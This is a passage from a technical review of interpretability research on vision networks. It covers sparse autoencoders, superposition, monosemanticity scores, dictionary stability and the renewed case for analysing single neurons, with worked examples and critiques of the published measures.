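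Bereska and colleagues also tested the prediction that training a network to resist adversarial attacks reduces superposition. If feature directions overlap, an attacker can make many tiny changes whose interference adds up on one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In convolutional networks and an 18-layer ResNet, adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was hard or the network was small. But on easy tasks with capacity to spare, the number of effective features rose even as the networks became more robust.

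This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. But the result is only as reliable as the sparse autoencoder used to obtain it, which can split one feature of the network into several directions. The formula would then count each direction as a separate feature.

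## Do learned directions describe vision networks better than units do?

If many features are directions that don't line up with single units, labelling units will miss them, however good the labels are. Since 2023, researchers have usually looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small model that learns them from a layer's activations without a list of concepts. When researchers scored units and learned directions in CLIP on the same measure, the directions scored far higher. Much of that gap probably comes from the measure itself, and the units came from layers where there was little reason to expect each unit to match a single concept.

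### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the list of $d$ activations that a layer produces at one position. The encoder turns it into a longer list $z$, with one number for each learned direction. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ as a sum of the active directions $d_i$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

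$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second, the sparsity term, penalises all activity in $z$, so training favours rebuilding each $x$ from only a few directions. The full set of directions is called a dictionary, and it often has several times as many entries as the layer has units.

In the four-unit example of superposition, cars activate units A and C with strength 1. Rebuilding $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ from the unit axes takes two activations of 1, which makes the sparsity term $2\lambda$. Using a direction of length 1 halfway between A and C takes only one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the term to about $1.41\lambda$. If cars are common enough, the SAE will therefore learn a separate direction for them, although no unit in the layer is a car unit.

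The penalty also shrinks correct activations, so many newer SAEs drop it. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and a BatchTopK SAE does the same over a whole batch of inputs. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to produce a rough reconstruction from its first few directions alone, then better ones from progressively larger groups.

An SAE's directions come without labels, so researchers label them much as they label units, from the images that activate them most or by steering. To check such labels, Ferrando and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark the region that a label describes, then measured its IoU with the region where the direction was active. The average was between 0.20 and 0.23 for every labelling method they tried. They computed it only on the images that activated the direction most, so it doesn't count the cases in which the direction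 misses the concept and isn't directly comparable with Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

SAEs first became popular for language models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes early work on the small language model Pythia-70M, in which SAE directions were less polysemantic than those from older statistical methods, particularly in the earlier layers. Bereska and colleagues report that in 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI got similar results with GPT-4. We can't tell from these results whether the method works on images.

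### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the first five layers of the network studied in the circuits research, including the layer with the well-studied curve detectors. She tested the learned directions on drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations for which the layer had no unit.

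Gorton also looked at unit 359 in the same layer, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a fault of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The highest activation of the double-curve direction fell, while those of the two single-curve directions rose. In an earlier layer, a unit that the circuits researchers could not categorise split into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns.

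Gorton chose her example images from ten equal intervals of activation, which avoids the main weakness of showing only the top images. But she calls the work a very early report, and she presents examples without counting how many directions are this clean.

The SAE's sparsity term could also explain the new curve detectors. The network may represent a curve's orientation as a continuous quantity, through the relative activations of neighbouring units. A curve halfway between two units' orientations would activate both a little, and the sparsity term would favour giving that combination its own direction, as it did with the car. The "missing" detectors would then correspond to orientations that the units already represented jointly. The double-curve unit is better evidence for hidden features, because its two orientations are too far apart for this explanation.

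An SAE can also find only what is in the part of the layer it is trained on. InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton at first trained SAEs on one branch at a time, assuming each feature would stay within one. When she trained on all the branches together, many features seemed to be spread across them. No feature lay entirely on the branch known for its curve detectors, and the most concentrated one had about 80 percent of its weight there.

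### Suppressing blue feathers

Most later vision SAEs are for transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a residual stream for each, as a language model does for each piece of text. CLIP's image network is often a vision transformer. DINOv2 is also one, and it learned from images without labels or text.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE with 24,576 directions on a late layer of each network. To test a direction, they changed its activation from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ and added back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild:

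$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i.$$

The SAE's errors cancel, so the experiment ablates one direction instead of one unit. In a picture of a blue jay, CLIP's most active direction on the wing seemed to represent blue feathers. Reducing its activation changed the predicted species to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a direction for sand made a segmentation model label the sandy patches as earth or water, while its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

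These are good tests of a label because the label predicts what kind of mistake will follow. But they are selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such predictions fail. They also don't run the same test on single units, although changing a single unit can have similar effects (removing one bed unit made AlexNet much worse at recognising bedrooms).

They also found directions in CLIP for Brazil and for accidents that worked across photographs, flags and cartoons. The closest direction to "Brazil" in DINOv2 responded most strongly to lamps. They conclude that learning from text gave CLIP these more abstract concepts. That is plausible and fits the Spider-Man unit found in CLIP in 2021. But failing to find a direction in one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because another SAE trained on the same network may well contain different directions.

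Researchers have applied SAEs to image generators too. *Unpacking SDXL Turbo* (Surkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that different blocks of a fast diffusion model specialise, for example in a picture's composition or in its colours and style. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) removes unwanted concepts from a diffusion model's pictures by suppressing SAE directions.

### Units and directions on the same scale

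Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, made the most direct comparison. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a unit or direction are to one another. A separate network, DINOv2, gives the similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, the score is the weighted average

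$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

The paper's printed formula instead divides by the number of pairs. With that formula, a direction that is inactive on most images could never score close to 1, so the published scores presumably come from the weighted average described in the text.

The table gives the highest score in each of five layers of CLIP, as a range over the layers:

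| What they scored | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best unit, without an SAE | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best direction, SAE as wide as the layer | 0.57–0.73 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Best direction, SAE 4 times as wide | 0.71–0.86 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Best direction, SAE 64 times as wide | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The advantage extends beyond the best directions. In the last layer, about 90 percent of the directions in a Matryoshka SAE of the same width scored higher than the original units. As the dictionary grew, scores across the whole dictionary rose until it was four times as wide as the layer and then fell, although the best single direction's score kept improving.

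A best score of 0.01 among all the units of a layer is suspiciously low. Activations in the residual stream can be positive or negative, so after rescaling, a typical image ends up in the middle of the range instead of at zero. Suppose a collection has 50 pictures of parrots and 950 of unrelated things, where any two parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have 0. A direction with activation 1 on parrots and 0 elsewhere scores 0.8, but a unit with activation 1 on parrots and 0.5 elsewhere scores about 0.007, because its many moderate activations on the other pictures outweigh those on the parrots. Both still separate the parrots perfectly from the other pictures and have the same top images.

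At least one CLIP unit does mix concepts, responding to objects as different as cellphones and rulers. But the score doesn't distinguish a mixed unit from a selective one that is always somewhat active, so the gap between 0.01 and 0.8 greatly exaggerates the difference in selectivity. Keeping only each unit's strongest activations before scoring, as Network Dissection does, would make the comparison fairer.

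The choice of layers also matters, because the rotation tests had already suggested that single axes are much less special in a residual stream than in a convolutional network. Pach and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against labelling single numbers in CLIP's residual stream, but it has little bearing on the fifth layer of AlexNet.

They checked their score against people's judgement. Mechanical Turk workers saw the top 16 images for each of two units or directions and chose the set that looked more similar and focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 56 percent when the two scores were nearly equal and 94 percent when they were furthest apart. This shows that the score reflects how consistent the top images look, which the 2014 raters also judged.

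SAE directions also lose some of the information in a layer's activations. A unit-by-unit description keeps all of it, though it can be hard to read. With 20 active directions per image, the Matryoshka SAE reproduced only 66.8 percent of the variation in the last layer's activations. With one active direction, the scores were higher, but it reproduced 31.3 percent.

Pach and colleagues then used the directions to steer LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a white image and asked for a love poem while raising the activation of a direction for pencils. As they raised it further, the poem shifted towards pencils and eventually was about nothing else. They also asked for a one-word description of the white image while setting each of 1,000 directions in turn to a high value. The average similarity between the word and the direction's top images rose from 0.212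 to 0.259. This rise is about half the gap between random pairs of word and image, which score 0.185, and correct pairs, which score 0.283.

### Scores that disagree

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) returned to an older standard by comparing directions with concepts that people had marked in images. They used bird photographs with labelled attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. They treated each direction as on or off for each image and used the F1 score to measure how well it matched a concept. Because an SAE often splits one concept into several directions, they also matched each concept to a group of up to three directions, which counted as on if any member was on. These groups consistently matched concepts better than single directions did.

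Grouping directions with "or" is useful if one direction detects striped bellies on sparrows and another detects them on woodpeckers. It doesn't help if one detects stripes and another detects bellies, because the group would also be on for striped wings. Their own example of a split concept is of this second kind, and would need the "and" that Mu and Andreas's formulas allowed.

Their more important test uses pairs of images. An image editor changes one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a striped belly, and leaves the rest alone. If the labels are right, the directions matched to the new attribute should switch on and those matched to the old one should switch off. The score is

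$$\Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change, between −1 and 1, in whether the matched group is on. For the everyday scenes, the editor only removes objects, so there is only the second term.

This score fell almost to zero for untrained SAEs with random weights, as it should, but the monosemanticity score barely changed. Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over whole dictionaries, which isn't quite what it was designed for, but the result fits the parrot example. If a measure can't distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, a high value isn't good evidence that training found anything.

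They also found that a larger dictionary can be worse. On the bird images, TopK SAEs matched the attribute labels better as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 directions, but their image-pair score peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. The extra directions correlated with the attributes but didn't respond correctly when the attributes changed. Every SAE also matched the bird labels much less well than linear classifiers trained on the same activations, one for each attribute. Each classifier also learns a direction, so the activations contained directions that matched the attributes better, but the SAEs didn't find them. When researchers can name a concept in advance, this favours learning its direction from labelled examples, as in Net2Vec, over finding one without labels.

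*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) tested 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and dataset. In nearly all of them, the SAE reproduced over 90 percent of the variation in the activations. But when Gemma predicted activations from its own descriptions of the directions, the average correlation with the real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without learning directions that are easy to explain.

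Most of the usual quality measures also did not agree with one another. The directions in sparser SAEs overlapped more, the opposite of what the theory of superposition suggests. The study also found no clear relationship between the monosemanticity score and Gemma's predictions. Its monosemanticity scores were small, at most 0.106, and the sparsest SAEs tended to have the lowest, whereas Pach and colleagues found that sparser SAEs score higher. Dividing by the number of pairs, as in the printed formula, would produce this pattern, so the two studies may have computed different quantities under the same name.

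The low correlations may be partly due to the image captions that Gemma worked from. In a survey, 16 people tried the same task for a direction for branches and one for water. Gemma's accuracy on an image correlated with theirs at 0.62, which gives the method some support. But only 14 images were usable, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87.

### Two training runs, two dictionaries

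The units of a trained network are the same for everyone who studies it, but SAE directions depend on how the SAE was trained. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same kind of SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They then paired up the directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$ of two dictionaries in the best possible way, $\pi$, and averaged their cosine similarity over all $m$ pairs:

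$$\text{stability} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two dictionaries are identical. For DINOv2, with 2,000 directions, the results were:

| Method | Stability | Variation reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 0.93 | 55.5% |
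| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are replaced. The average alone can't show this, because it would be the same if every direction had rotated by about 57 degrees. Either way, a claim such as "this network has a feature for barbers" is hard to defend if it depends on the random seed.

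To fix this, they require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction. This keeps the SAE from learning directions that point away from the data, and the table shows that reconstruction is almost as accurate as without the constraint.

Stable directions could still be wrong, since a constraint may make every run learn the same wrong directions. But the new SAEs also learned directions closer to those the network is known to use. In the largest dictionaries for a ResNet, the average similarity between each class direction in the output layer and the closest learned direction rose from 0.31 to 0.62.

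In another test, each image was a collage of four objects, and the SAE had as many directions as there were kinds of object. A single direction had to show whether an object was present. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE was 81 percent accurate and the relaxed archetypal SAE was 94 percent accurate. With between 9 and 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, so 81 percent is not a very good score.

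Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that, in a simplified setting, SAEs generally can't recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two share one in opposite directions, so the layer holds only 0.5 and 0.2 (1.0 − 0.8). The SAE recovers the three values as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the second feature look weaker than the first, although it was the strongest, and loses the third entirely.

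This limit is partly due to the layer itself. Feature values of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activations as 0.2 and 0, so no method that looks only at these activations can tell the two cases apart. The problem is also less common than "generally can't" suggests. If two opposed features are independent and each is active 5 percent of the time, then when one is active, the other is also active only 5 percent of the time. Such overlaps would be more common if many features shared each dimension.

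### When a direction may be the wrong shape

Even a perfectly stable dictionary rests on the assumption that a concept is a direction. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from this assumption but came to doubt it. They trained a stable SAE with 32,000 directions on DINOv2, allowing eight to be active per patch. The directions combined many units rather than matching single ones, which is more evidence against labelling the units of a residual stream.

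Some of the directions would be very hard to label from the image patches that activate them most strongly. One kind, important for classification, is active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. Those patches would show only background, so a person or a captioning model would probably name the background. Seeing that the direction depends on the object requires looking at where it isn't active.

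The directions were further from perpendicular than the simplest version of superposition predicts. Those important for the same task clustered together, and some formed opposite pairs that looked like the two ends of one scale. *Into the Rabbit Hull* therefore proposes that the network represents each patch by its position among a few typical examples, or archetypes. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its activations would be the sum of these positions. This matches attention in a transformer, where each head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds up these outputs.

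On this view, a concept is a bounded region around an archetype. Steering activations past the archetype would therefore move them out of the region where they mean anything, whereas if a concept were a direction, steering further would always mean "more rabbit". This is still a hypothesis, and the learned directions were useful enough to lead the researchers to it.

Ivanov and colleagues make a related objection using rock, paper, scissors. If a network arranges the three moves as a triangle in a plane, an SAE returns three separate directions and loses the triangle. They also cite a study of a small language model in which controlling refusals required ablating 2,538 SAE directions, and backup directions became active as others were suppressed. This kind of redundancy had already made ablating single units misleading, and SAEs apparently don't remove it.

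### Keeping the unit but splitting it

Some researchers start with a polysemantic unit and separate its meanings by looking at its inputs. *PURE* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) identifies which units in earlier layers contributed to each of a unit's strong activations. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, cat images should activate it through different earlier units than car images do. The method groups the activations by which earlier units contributed and treats each group as a separate "virtual" unit. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, this separated the meanings better than grouping by the activations themselves.

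Hesse and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the same kind of difference in the previous layer to rewrite the weights and split one mixed channel into several channels with one concept each. Both methods keep a clear link to the original unit, which an SAE direction often lacks. But they can only separate concepts that already activate some unit noticeably, so they would miss a feature that activates a hundred units only weakly.

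*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether newer networks have units that are easier for people to understand. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't make the units easier to understand, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. This supports Olah and colleagues' impression that GoogLeNet's units were unusually meaningful.

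### The renewed case for units

The best-known practical setback for SAEs concerns only language models. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests with classifiers built on SAE directions. These did worse on new kinds of request than simple linear classifiers on the original activations, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. In Klotz and colleagues' work on birds, a linear classifier also made better use of the same activations.

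Later that year, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, argued for going back to neurons, also in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a better estimate of each neuron's contribution, circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE directions. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. Sarah Schwettmann, a co-author, had earlier worked on MILAN and MAIA.

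Transluce's result doesn't contradict Pach and colleagues' low scores for CLIP's units. Transluce studied neurons inside the MLPs, each of which passes through its own activation function, while Pach and colleagues scored axes of the residual stream, which have no activation function. A study like Transluce's on the MLP neurons of a vision transformer would be more informative than another comparison in the residual stream.

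OpenAI tried changing the model instead of the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly, became small enough to read neuron by neuron. These models need much more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, and their circuits don't explain networks already trained in the usual way.
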